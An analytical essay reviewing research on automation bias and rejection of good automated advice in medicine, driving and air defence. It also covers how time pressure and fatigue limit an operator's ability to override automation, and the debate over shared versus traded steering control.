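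The 26% figure is a relative increase in wrong decisions among clinicians who received wrong advice, compared with clinicians who had no software. If 40% of clinicians would get a difficult case wrong unaided, a 26% increase would bring that to about 50%, not 66%. The comparison leaves out cases where the advice is right, so it doesn't show that the software is harmful overall. Most of the studies in the review found that decision support improved performance.

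Three of the four studies gave clinicians only one task, which suggests that automation bias isn't just a result of having too much to do. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 final-year medical students on a simulated prescribing system. On simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, partly because the students consulted less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

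#### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

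| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare ratings made with wrong suggestions with ratings made with right ones, not with unaided ratings. Some of the gap therefore exists because right suggestions improved accuracy, and the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

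#### Pathologists who had their own answer

In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common.

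The 38 cases are 7% of all the assisted estimates, but that total includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so the AI could not have misled her out of a correct answer. Experts must have followed a larger share of the wrong recommendations, unless every recommendation was wrong, so the 7% is less reassuring than it looks beside the radiologists' results. The pathologists may also have been harder to mislead because they had their own answer to compare with the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion before they rated each mammogram, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

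#### Diagnosis and language models

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals to significantly below their baseline. Correct recommendations reportedly increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. That probably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

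Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce fluent, confident explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that this could make automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found significant automation bias in physicians' diagnoses when the language model they were using was wrong. This is evidence that the bias occurs with these models, but to show that fluency makes it worse, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in confident prose and in a plainer form.

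### When operators reject good suggestions

Drivers can also follow automation too little. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 drivers in a simulator. Before each trip, the car told the driver that it was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. It then made a suggestion about choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding another car, and the screen froze until the driver pressed a key to decide. The researchers had set in advance which suggestions were right, but never showed drivers the outcomes.

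Drivers followed the suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always less often than that accuracy. This is a poor strategy for a driver who has no other evidence and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. She will be right in 90% of cases if she always follows a 90% accurate system, but in only 82% if she follows it 90% of the time and chooses at random when to refuse (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

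The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad, though. Zhang and colleagues had asked 315 other people to rate the possible outcomes from −10 to 10. On average, they gave 5.57 to avoiding a real collision, −3.96 to failing to avoid one, 2.77 to correctly driving on and 0.25 to avoiding a car that posed no danger. Suppose the car says that there is no need to avoid anything, and it is right with probability p. Following this suggestion is worth

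2.77p − 3.96(1 − p)

and avoiding anyway is worth

0.25p + 5.57(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.79. A driver with these values should refuse to drive on if the system is 60% accurate, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. At 90%, she should follow it. It is therefore sometimes sensible to refuse a correct suggestion as a precaution, but the drivers were more reluctant at 90% and 99% accuracy than these ratings justify.

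The study shows how people use a stated accuracy, but not whether they notice mistakes. It had no condition without suggestions, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the drivers' responses to correct suggestions from their responses to wrong ones. On a real road, the driver might also see the other car herself.

#### False alarms, visible errors and the operator's own opinion

Frequent false alarms can lead people to reject good suggestions, as in alert fatigue, but a system doesn't have to be wrong often to lose their trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it demonstrably performs better than people do. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one, an expectation that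 can easily lead to disappointment. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had and they should have trusted themselves more than the aid.

People also reject advice that conflicts with their own view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 paper, discusses an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a language model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. If the physicians had adopted its answers, they would presumably have done better. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may have asked the model poor questions or not consulted it much.

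Military accidents have happened both when operators followed a system's wrong output and when they acted contrary to its correct output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, their example of harm from a bias against automation. In 1988 the crew of an AEGIS cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might.

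Accidents like these can't show how often crews follow wrong advice or reject good advice, because nobody investigates the routine cases where crews judge the advice correctly. The crews were also under severe stress, so their errors may have had causes other than too much or too little trust in the machine.

### Is it a bias to follow a reliable aid?

A pathologist who changes her estimate because a usually accurate program gives a different one may just be making good use of evidence. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for how confident the experts were. Those who switched may have been unsure and had good experience with the program, which would make deferring to it rational. On this view, only someone who is confident that the program is wrong and follows it anyway would be biased, and a sceptic may doubt that such people exist.

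Jovchevski and colleagues reject this objection. They argue that trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. The operator's self-confidence may explain why she relied on the system, but it doesn't determine whether she should have. They would judge whether she trusted it too much by checking whether relying on it led to correct decisions.

Judging by outcomes can also make helpful deference look like automation bias. If the doctor in the earlier example, who is right 85% of the time, always deferred to the software, which is right 90% of the time, she would become more accurate. But she would also abandon 8 or 9 correct answers in every 100 cases, and a researcher who counted only those would find automation bias in more than 8% of cases.

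A fairer question would be whether switching did more good than harm. In Rosbach's experiment, it did harm in 38 cases and good in 29, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a better argument with the example of a loan officer. He thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. A scoring program rates her as high risk. He knows that its training data included too few people with incomes like hers, but he defers to it because it has generally been accurate. He is biased even though he is unsure of himself, because he has a specific reason to doubt the program's rating of this applicant. The program's average accuracy matters less when he knows that its training data included too few applicants like her.

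In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying that person's past choices. Among those who thought the stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that they believed came from an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert made no significant difference. The participants had no obvious reason to think that an AI could predict a stranger better than an expert could, so this result is hard to explain as rational deference.

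Following an aid without checking it may also be reasonable, since checking takes effort and may not be worthwhile if the aid is nearly always right. But students who had the aid in Skitka's flight task missed errors that a glance at the gauges would have revealed. If they were saving attention for the joystick, it didn't measurably help them, because they tracked the target no better than students without the aid and found the work no easier.

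Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, especially if it is much better than people at a task and they can't check its work in a reasonable time. They count an error as automation bias only if the operator could realistically have recognised the evidence against the machine. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds approving each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system, during the war in Gaza. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths come from misuse of the system, not automation bias.

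This affects who is to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence, and argue that strong bias undermines the operator's autonomy and her duty to use her own judgement. It makes less difference to final control, because an operator who rationally follows a 90% accurate aid in every case still lets through all its mistakes.

### Do warnings, accountability and practice help?

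Warning people about automation bias helps a little. In Skitka's second experiment, one group was told in the usual training that they could check the aid's instructions. A second group was told that they had to check them. A third was taught about the bias itself, the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Can check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
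| Told about the bias | 2.59 |

Only explaining the bias to students made a significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third, but those students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. People who know about the bias may examine an instruction more carefully when it arrives, but when the aid misses an event, they receive no instruction that would prompt them to check.

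Warnings could also make people reject good advice. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a warning reduces the share of wrong suggestions that people follow from 65% to 43%. If it also reduces the share of correct suggestions they follow from 95% to 85%, they make about 18 mistakes per 100 suggestions instead of 11. Skitka reported only the two kinds of error for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the students became better at telling good instructions from bad ones or just more reluctant to follow any.

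Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But this finding came from a later analysis of pilots who already differed in how accountable they felt, so feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

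Accountability can encourage operators to follow a system's suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that software could reliably predict whether someone would reoffend, yet preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe a US system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers. If an organisation investigates only the people who override the system, operators are safest agreeing with it.

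Training operators with an aid that sometimes fails is more promising, at least for reducing complacency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Those who checked least were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. But research on algorithm aversion suggests that seeing failures can put people off a good system, so trainees need to practise with correct suggestions as well.

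Alberdi, writing about alerting systems, argues that the term "over-reliance" is misleading because it implies that the problem is the operator's attitude. Organisations then respond with training and new procedures, which address only some of the causes. A radiologist might miss an unmarked cancer because she trusts the software too much, but she might also miss it because the software's marks drew her eyes elsewhere, and telling her to trust the software less would do little to prevent that.

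## What do time pressure and fatigue do to the power to override?

Many operators have to judge suggestions in a hurry, at the end of a long shift, or after a bad night's sleep. Time pressure gives them less time to override a suggestion, and fatigue can increase the time they need to do so.

### A time budget for one override

Suppose lane-keeping software follows an old road marking through roadworks and steers a car out of its lane. For illustration, the car starts 0.9 metres from the edge of the lane and moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, so it will cross the edge in 1.8 seconds. An alert driver might use the time like this:

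| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the car is drifting | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Deciding that the software is wrong | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Turning the wheel enough to stop the drift | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |

If she takes 0.3 seconds longer on any of these steps, perhaps because she is glancing at a mirror, the car ends up about 5 centimetres over the line. She still overrides the software, with no more force than before.

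Average times can mislead when the margin is this small. Suppose the driver takes 1.6 seconds on average, and her times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. She will be too late about 25% of the time. Adding 0.3 seconds to her average raises that to about 63%.

A designer can change the time available to override more than a driver can. If the software moves the car sideways at half the speed, the driver has 3.6 seconds instead of 1.8, and her margin grows from 0.2 seconds to 2. But this limit would also slow the system when it is right, including when it is steering away from a collision.

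The driver could save half a second by not judging the software at all. Researchers put people under time pressure to find out whether they skip that judgment.

### Does time pressure make people follow the machine?

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets with an automated aid in a simulated drone task. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

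Time pressure can improve performance because people with plenty of time often reject good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Those under time pressure tended to comply, and they matched or beat the aid. The paper, a follow-up to that work, found that this benefit had limits.

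Better results of this kind can come with less control, because an operator may keep complying after the conditions that made it useful have changed. If she learns to accept every suggestion from an aid that is right 95% of the time, and does the same with one that is right 70% of the time, she will be wrong in 30 cases out of 100 instead of 5. Being hurried also makes it harder for her to find out which kind of aid she has.

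Rieger and Manzey (2020) found no such benefit from time pressure. In two laboratory experiments, people inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In one experiment the aid gave its advice before people looked at the image, and in the other after they had looked but before they made a final decision.

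When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy whether or not people had an aid, but when it came afterwards, time pressure hurt only those without one. Advice can apparently make up for some of what a person misses in a hurried inspection, but only if it comes afterwards. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were still rejecting some good advice under pressure.

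#### Less checking or different judgement?

Hurried people may look at less evidence or weigh the same evidence differently, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. To separate the two, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey made people uncover each X-ray image bit by bit with a mouse (*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 2021). One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. In half of the trials, participants also had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

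The hurried group answered faster and was worse at detecting threats. When the bag contained no threat, they also uncovered less of the image before deciding. A screener can stop looking once she finds a weapon, but to be sure that a bag is safe she has to see the whole image, because good judgement can't help her with the parts she hasn't uncovered. Haste may therefore make it particularly hard to notice when an aid has missed a threat, since there is no marked object to check.

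Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, asked people to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People caught fewer of the aid's mistakes and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. Displays that showed more of the basis for the advice made them more accurate. A designer who can't give operators more time might therefore help them by making the evidence quicker to check, though a fuller explanation takes longer to read.

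Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure appeared to make the consequences of pathologists' harmful changes of mind worse, because the pathologists relied more heavily on the wrong advice. It did not make those changes more common. Counting only how often people change their minds would miss this effect, because an expert who moves her estimate from 40% to 45% and one who moves it from 40% to 70% would each count as one change.

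*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), also a study of 28 pathology experts, examined cases where the AI repeated the expert's own mistake. The experts kept closer to the AI's advice when it matched their error. Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect, possibly because they had too little time to be reassured by the agreement. An AI that repeats an expert's mistake can't help her correct it, so she would need a second source of evidence and time to consult it.

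People also differ in how they use help under pressure. Swaroop and colleagues (2023) gave participants logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance and found that time pressure changed which forms were most useful. How often a person over-relied on the AI was a key predictor of how they used each form. The same deadline may lead some operators to follow good advice and others to follow bad advice as well.

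*The Perils of Automation Bias* (Chierici, 2025) gives a much more alarming figure, crediting Dudek and Schulte with finding in 2024 that people follow AI into errors 30–90% of the time in time-sensitive decisions. This is a second-hand summary, and even an accurate rate would not show the effect of time pressure without a comparison rate for unhurried people.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people with less time usually check less and are worse at detecting the aid's mistakes. Time pressure increases reliance on the aid in some tasks but not in others. The participants knew their deadlines in advance and faced no danger, so the results may not carry over to an operator who doesn't know how long she has and thinks she is under attack.

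### The Patriot shootdowns

The crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait were in roughly that position in the early hours of 23 March 2003. Their system showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. This is more than 30 times as long as the driver has in the illustration, but the crew had little evidence to use it on:

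| Possible check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Ask the aircraft electronically whether it was friendly | It did not answer, most likely because of a power fault that its crew did not know about |
| Use a simpler identification code that coalition aircraft shared | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Compare notes with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so contact went through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery |
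| Compare the track with known missiles | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them |

The British board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore their most useful form of override. But if the aircraft had really been a missile, waiting might have killed them. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement. They had the authority to hold fire, but the army had given them little reason to use it. The shooting happened at 2.48 a.m. local time, although the board did not list fatigue as a contributory factor.

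The British account describes the crew as launching the missile, so the decision was formally closer to consent than to a veto. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". If an operator expects to approve, and does so within a minute on the system's own evidence, her approval works much like a veto she is unlikely to use.

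The Patriot system was involved in two other incidents. One battery shot down an American fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In the other, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had misread one flight in 4,000, it would have produced about ten false targets, slightly more than the nine real ones. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, where most fast objects coming towards a battery would be hostile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, crews needed to be much more suspicious of each warning, but they had the same minute to decide.

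The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and better links between air defence systems, which seem at least as important. With an extra approval button, the crew in Kuwait would still have been deciding on the same evidence. More caution would also have carried risks, since the board judged that Patriots had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

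### Sleep loss, long hours and monotony

"Fatigue" covers several problems with different remedies. Sleep loss comes from being awake too long or at hours when people normally sleep. Long hours wear people down even after a good night's sleep, especially if the work is demanding. Attention can also decline within the first half-hour of watching for rare events, even in a rested person at the start of a shift.

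#### Tired people sometimes check more

In an experiment published in 2011, Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin found that sleepy operators put more effort into checking the machine, although one might expect them to save effort by trusting it.

Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. When a fault occurred, an alarm sounded and an automated aid diagnosed it. For half of the students, the aid could also manage the fault once they confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings one at a time.

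The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students encountered this mistake during the day and the other half at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The researchers think the students knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. The drawback was that at night they rated their effort higher and were slower at a secondary task, which required them to click on an icon. While the more automated aid was available, the students who had it diagnosed faults as quickly at night as during the day, but they had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

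The difference between seven students and one rests on a single wrong diagnosis per person. By an exact test, a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the experiment is worth repeating. The students had also been warned to check the aid, and the alarm meant nobody had to notice a fault unprompted. The researchers suggest that the extra care may occur mainly when the workload is fairly low.

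At night the students also took about 3 seconds longer to order a repair, more than the 1.8 seconds available to the driver in the illustration. A tired pharmacist may be able to compensate by checking a prescription again, but a tired driver has no time for a second check when the car is leaving its lane.

The students' simple reactions were only slightly slower at night, averaging 309 milliseconds compared with 293 during the day. A 16-millisecond delay would use up less than a tenth of the driver's 0.2-second margin. The greater danger, which an average doesn't show, is that a sleepy person occasionally doesn't react at all. If the driver nods off for two seconds, the car will cross the line before she notices the drift.

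#### When the situation changes

Taking more care may not help if a tired person can't learn from what she finds. In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson describes a Washington State University experiment on how people adapt when circumstances change. Thirteen of the 26 volunteers went without sleep for 62 hours. All 26 had to learn by trial and error which numbers on a screen to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them.

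Rested volunteers worked out the new rule after seeing between 8 and 16 numbers, while those without sleep were still struggling after 40. Few operators stay awake for 62 hours, so the result shows the effect of severe sleep loss rather than of tiredness at the end of a night shift. It still points to a weakness that the Berlin experiment could not detect, because the aid there made only one mistake. When an aid has been reliable for months and then starts to fail, the operator has to revise what she has learned about it.

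#### Losing attention while watching

In the 1940s, when Britain wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth studied how vigilance declines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and to report its occasional double steps. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

Automation can create this kind of work. A driver whose car steers itself along a motorway has less to do, which may make a long journey less tiring, but she has to stay ready for an event that might not happen for weeks.

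Familiarity with driver assistance seems to make drivers less ready to take over. In a study reported in 2020, the IIHS followed 20 volunteers for about a month. Those with Volvo's steering assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

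This small study measured how people behaved as they grew used to the system, not their fatigue. But the habit affects the same limited time for overriding. If a driver needs 0.3 seconds to bring her hands back to the wheel, she has no spare time left when she starts to steer.

### Helping a tired driver through the wheel

A guidance force might help a drowsy driver in two ways, by steering when she doesn't and by waking her up. Zheng Wang's group at the University of Tokyo reported in 2017 that haptic guidance could make up for the loss in lane following when drivers paid less visual attention. The torque also increased the drivers' visual attention. Wang, Suga and colleagues state in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) that guidance reduces the risk of leaving the lane when fatigue lowers attention.

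Griffiths and Gillespie had found that guidance reduced the demand on drivers' vision. The two results are compatible if a push on the wheel rouses a driver who is losing attention but lets an alert driver look away more. They suggest that designers should not infer one effect from a test of the other.

The usual protection against an unwanted push is to limit its strength. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control (2020)* describes an experiment that limited the motor to 5 N·m, roughly half what United Nations rules allow, so that drivers could override it "in all circumstances".

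A driver who has fallen asleep can't deliberately resist a force of even 1 newton, and a drowsy one may not try. Tired drivers might well loosen their grip and follow the guidance, as the distracted drivers tested by Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) tended to do, although distraction and fatigue differ. Following the guidance helps them as long as it has the right target.

### Why the person who needs more help is less able to refuse it

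A tired driver makes more mistakes, so there is a case for giving her stronger guidance, but she is also less likely to correct that guidance when it is wrong, which is a reason to weaken it. Some invented numbers show how these two effects might balance over 1,000 difficult moments on the road.

| | Alert driver | Tired driver |
|---|---|---|
| Her own mistakes without guidance | 2 | 20 |
| Mistakes that remain with weak guidance | 1 | 10 |
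| Mistakes that remain with strong guidance | 0.2 | 2 |
| Software errors she fails to correct, weak guidance | 5% | 20% |
| Software errors she fails to correct, strong guidance | 20% | 60% |

If the software makes w errors in these 1,000 moments, the tired driver is left with 10 + 0.2w uncorrected mistakes under weak guidance and 2 + 0.6w under strong guidance. Strong guidance is therefore better for her if w is below 20. For the alert driver, it is better only if w is below about 5.

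On these numbers, tiredness is a reason for stronger guidance across a wide range of software quality. This conclusion would change if tired drivers corrected even fewer of the software's errors, or if the software tended to fail in the same situations as the driver. Heavy rain, for example, can hide lane markings from both a tired driver and a camera.

Strong guidance can also make the tired driver safer while reducing her final control over the car. If the software makes 5 errors, she leaves 11 mistakes uncorrected under weak guidance and 5 under strong guidance. But 3 of those 5 are software errors that she failed to override, compared with 1 of the 11 under weak guidance.

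### Detecting that the operator is tired

Any system that adapts to fatigue has to measure it. A car can do this directly, for instance with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a sensor that records her heartbeat. It can also do this indirectly, from how she steers and keeps to her lane. The indirect method loses much of its value when the automation steers, because a sleepy driver's car no longer wanders across the lane.

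A camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are open and pointed at the road, but not whether she understands what she sees. Drivers can also learn to meet a monitor's requirements without becoming more attentive. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people driving Teslas learned to respond to attention reminders in time to stop them from escalating. The reminders changed what the drivers did, but an occasional nudge on the wheel doesn't prove that they were watching the road between nudges.

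Monitoring is also too slow to help once an override is under way. The original UN Regulation 171 allows five seconds before a hands-on request, in which time a car drifting at half a metre per second would move 2.5 metres. A monitor can help earlier by alerting a driver before she needs to intervene or preventing the automation from starting if she is already drowsy.

### Stronger guidance or a safe stop

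A system that detects fatigue can give the automation more authority. *Human–Machine Shared Control for Path Following Considering Driver Fatigue Characteristics* proposes estimating the driver's fatigue from her face and dividing the steering between her and the automation accordingly. It also updates its model of her steering over time, because a controller built around an alert driver would predict a tired driver's steering badly.

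Such a system can be wrong about both the road and the driver. Suppose low sun makes an alert driver squint, and the system classifies this as drowsiness. It strengthens its guidance just when glare may also be keeping it from detecting the lane correctly. The driver can see that it is steering badly, but she must now push harder to stop it. A cap on the force would still let her overpower the motor, and if the system clearly signaled the increase, she would at least know why the wheel felt different.

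No level of guidance force can restore control to a sleeping driver. UN Regulation 171 therefore requires the car to respond if she ignores escalating warnings, and eventually to stop. Stopping means she no longer has to correct steering errors, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is also dangerous. Stopping works best if the car can reach a hard shoulder or lay-by, which requires the automation to steer well without supervision.

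The driver also needs a way to override a safe stop. If the monitor wrongly judges her unresponsive, she may need to keep the car moving, for example to avoid stopping on a level crossing. But if she is unconscious and slumps against the wheel, the car shouldn't treat her weight as a command. Wang, in *Driver-automation mutual adaptation*, describes a shared-control system for drivers who want to intervene when the car begins a fail-safe manoeuvre. Their share of the control depends on how well they can control the car. This is a sensible aim, but the car would have only seconds to assess the ability of someone it has just judged unable to drive.

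### Limiting hours

Employers and regulators can also keep tired people away from the controls. In the European Union, most lorry drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel and may normally drive no more than nine hours a day. Airlines must also limit pilots' duty hours. These rules preserve the operator's ability to notice and judge as well as to steer, and they don't require a machine to detect her fatigue or her to admit to it.

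Limits on working hours don't apply to private motorists. They can't guarantee that a professional has slept during her time off, and a driver well within the limit may still be sleepy at 4 a.m. Shorter shifts may also mean more handovers, and the incoming operator needs time to learn what the automation has been doing.

Vigilance declines too quickly for a daily limit to prevent it. European airport security rules therefore normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Airports can arrange this because they have other screeners and other jobs to rotate them through. A driver alone on a motorway would have to stop to take such a break, because nobody can take over from her.

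## Is sharing the controls safer than supervising and taking over?

A tired driver on a motorway might prefer to let the car steer while she watches the road and takes over only if something goes wrong. She would then be trading control with the automation instead of sharing it. The same software can work either way, and she can usually override it in both cases, so a manufacturer has to decide which arrangement makes an override more likely to succeed.

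In a 2022 paper, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer judges between them. The paper grew out of debates the three had held in front of their students over ten years.

Supervising automation has six known problems. The operator may lose track of the road or of what the automation is doing, forget how to do the task by hand, or swing between having nothing to do and having too much. She may also take more risks because she feels protected, trust the automation too much, or find it so annoying that she turns it off.

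### The argument for sharing

Abbink accepts all six problems but blames them on trading control, not on automation itself. A supervisor has to work out from the car's movements or a display that something is wrong, and then take the wheel. A driver who shares the steering can feel what the motor is doing as it happens. She can correct it without switching it off, and her reflexes can help because she is already holding the wheel.

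His most striking evidence is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had let the car steer went off the road.

Airline pilots have traded control with autopilots for decades, but Abbink argues that driving is different because airlines select and train their pilots, seat them in pairs and give them strict procedures, and because pilots usually have far more time to react than drivers do. Drivers may have had no training with their cars' automation.

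His argument applies only while the driver is responsible for catching failures. He thinks trading control is the better design once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility whenever it is on.

### The argument for supervising

De Winter replies that sharing brings little benefit. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 with it. Software can keep a car in its lane better than people can, so a driver would be unnecessary if accuracy were the aim.

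The guidance also encouraged people to speed. Drivers in the same study averaged 113 km/h with it and 106 km/h without it, enough to add about 15% to the energy of a crash. Weakening the guidance above a set speed prevented this, but de Winter points out that a speed limiter could do so more directly.

Sharing also creates conflicts. If the driver wants to overtake while the software is steering to keep the car in its lane, they push against each other until one gives way. Better predictions of what drivers want would make these conflicts rarer but can't eliminate them. In another 2017 study, drivers rated lane-keeping assistance as less trustworthy than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found it uncomfortable.

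The driver also cannot always tell from the force whether the guidance is on. If she is already steering along its target path, the motor has little to correct and the push may be too faint to feel. If the system has switched off, she could then mistake the lack of force for a sign that she is on that path.

For emergencies, de Winter relies on a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020), in which automation steered to avoid a pedestrian. Sometimes it steered correctly, and sometimes it steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter and colleagues give his estimate of what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right 99% of the time:

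| Who steers | Collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

He adds that the automation would still have fewer collisions than shared control if it were right only 75% of the time.

These figures support automation, but not an arrangement in which the driver can take over. When the automation steered alone, it disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver couldn't intervene. The ten collisions were the 1% of cases in which the automation was wrong.

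The estimate also implies that drivers rarely managed to override the strong guidance. If automation alone does better even at 75% reliability, drivers with strong guidance must have failed to prevent at least 85% of the collisions that the automation was steering towards. Bhardwaj and colleagues warned that such guidance may be too strong to override when it fails. Weaker guidance is easier to resist, but drivers using it crashed in about 22% of the emergencies where the automation was right, compared with about 5% with strong guidance.

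The two also disagree about automatic emergency braking. Abbink leaves it out of the debate because it acts only at the last moment, when a driver can no longer do much. De Winter accuses him of excluding a successful form of traded control because it is inconvenient for his argument. I think de Winter is right if the question is how to prevent crashes. But emergency braking provides little evidence about whether a supervising driver can catch the car's mistakes, because it doesn't require her to.

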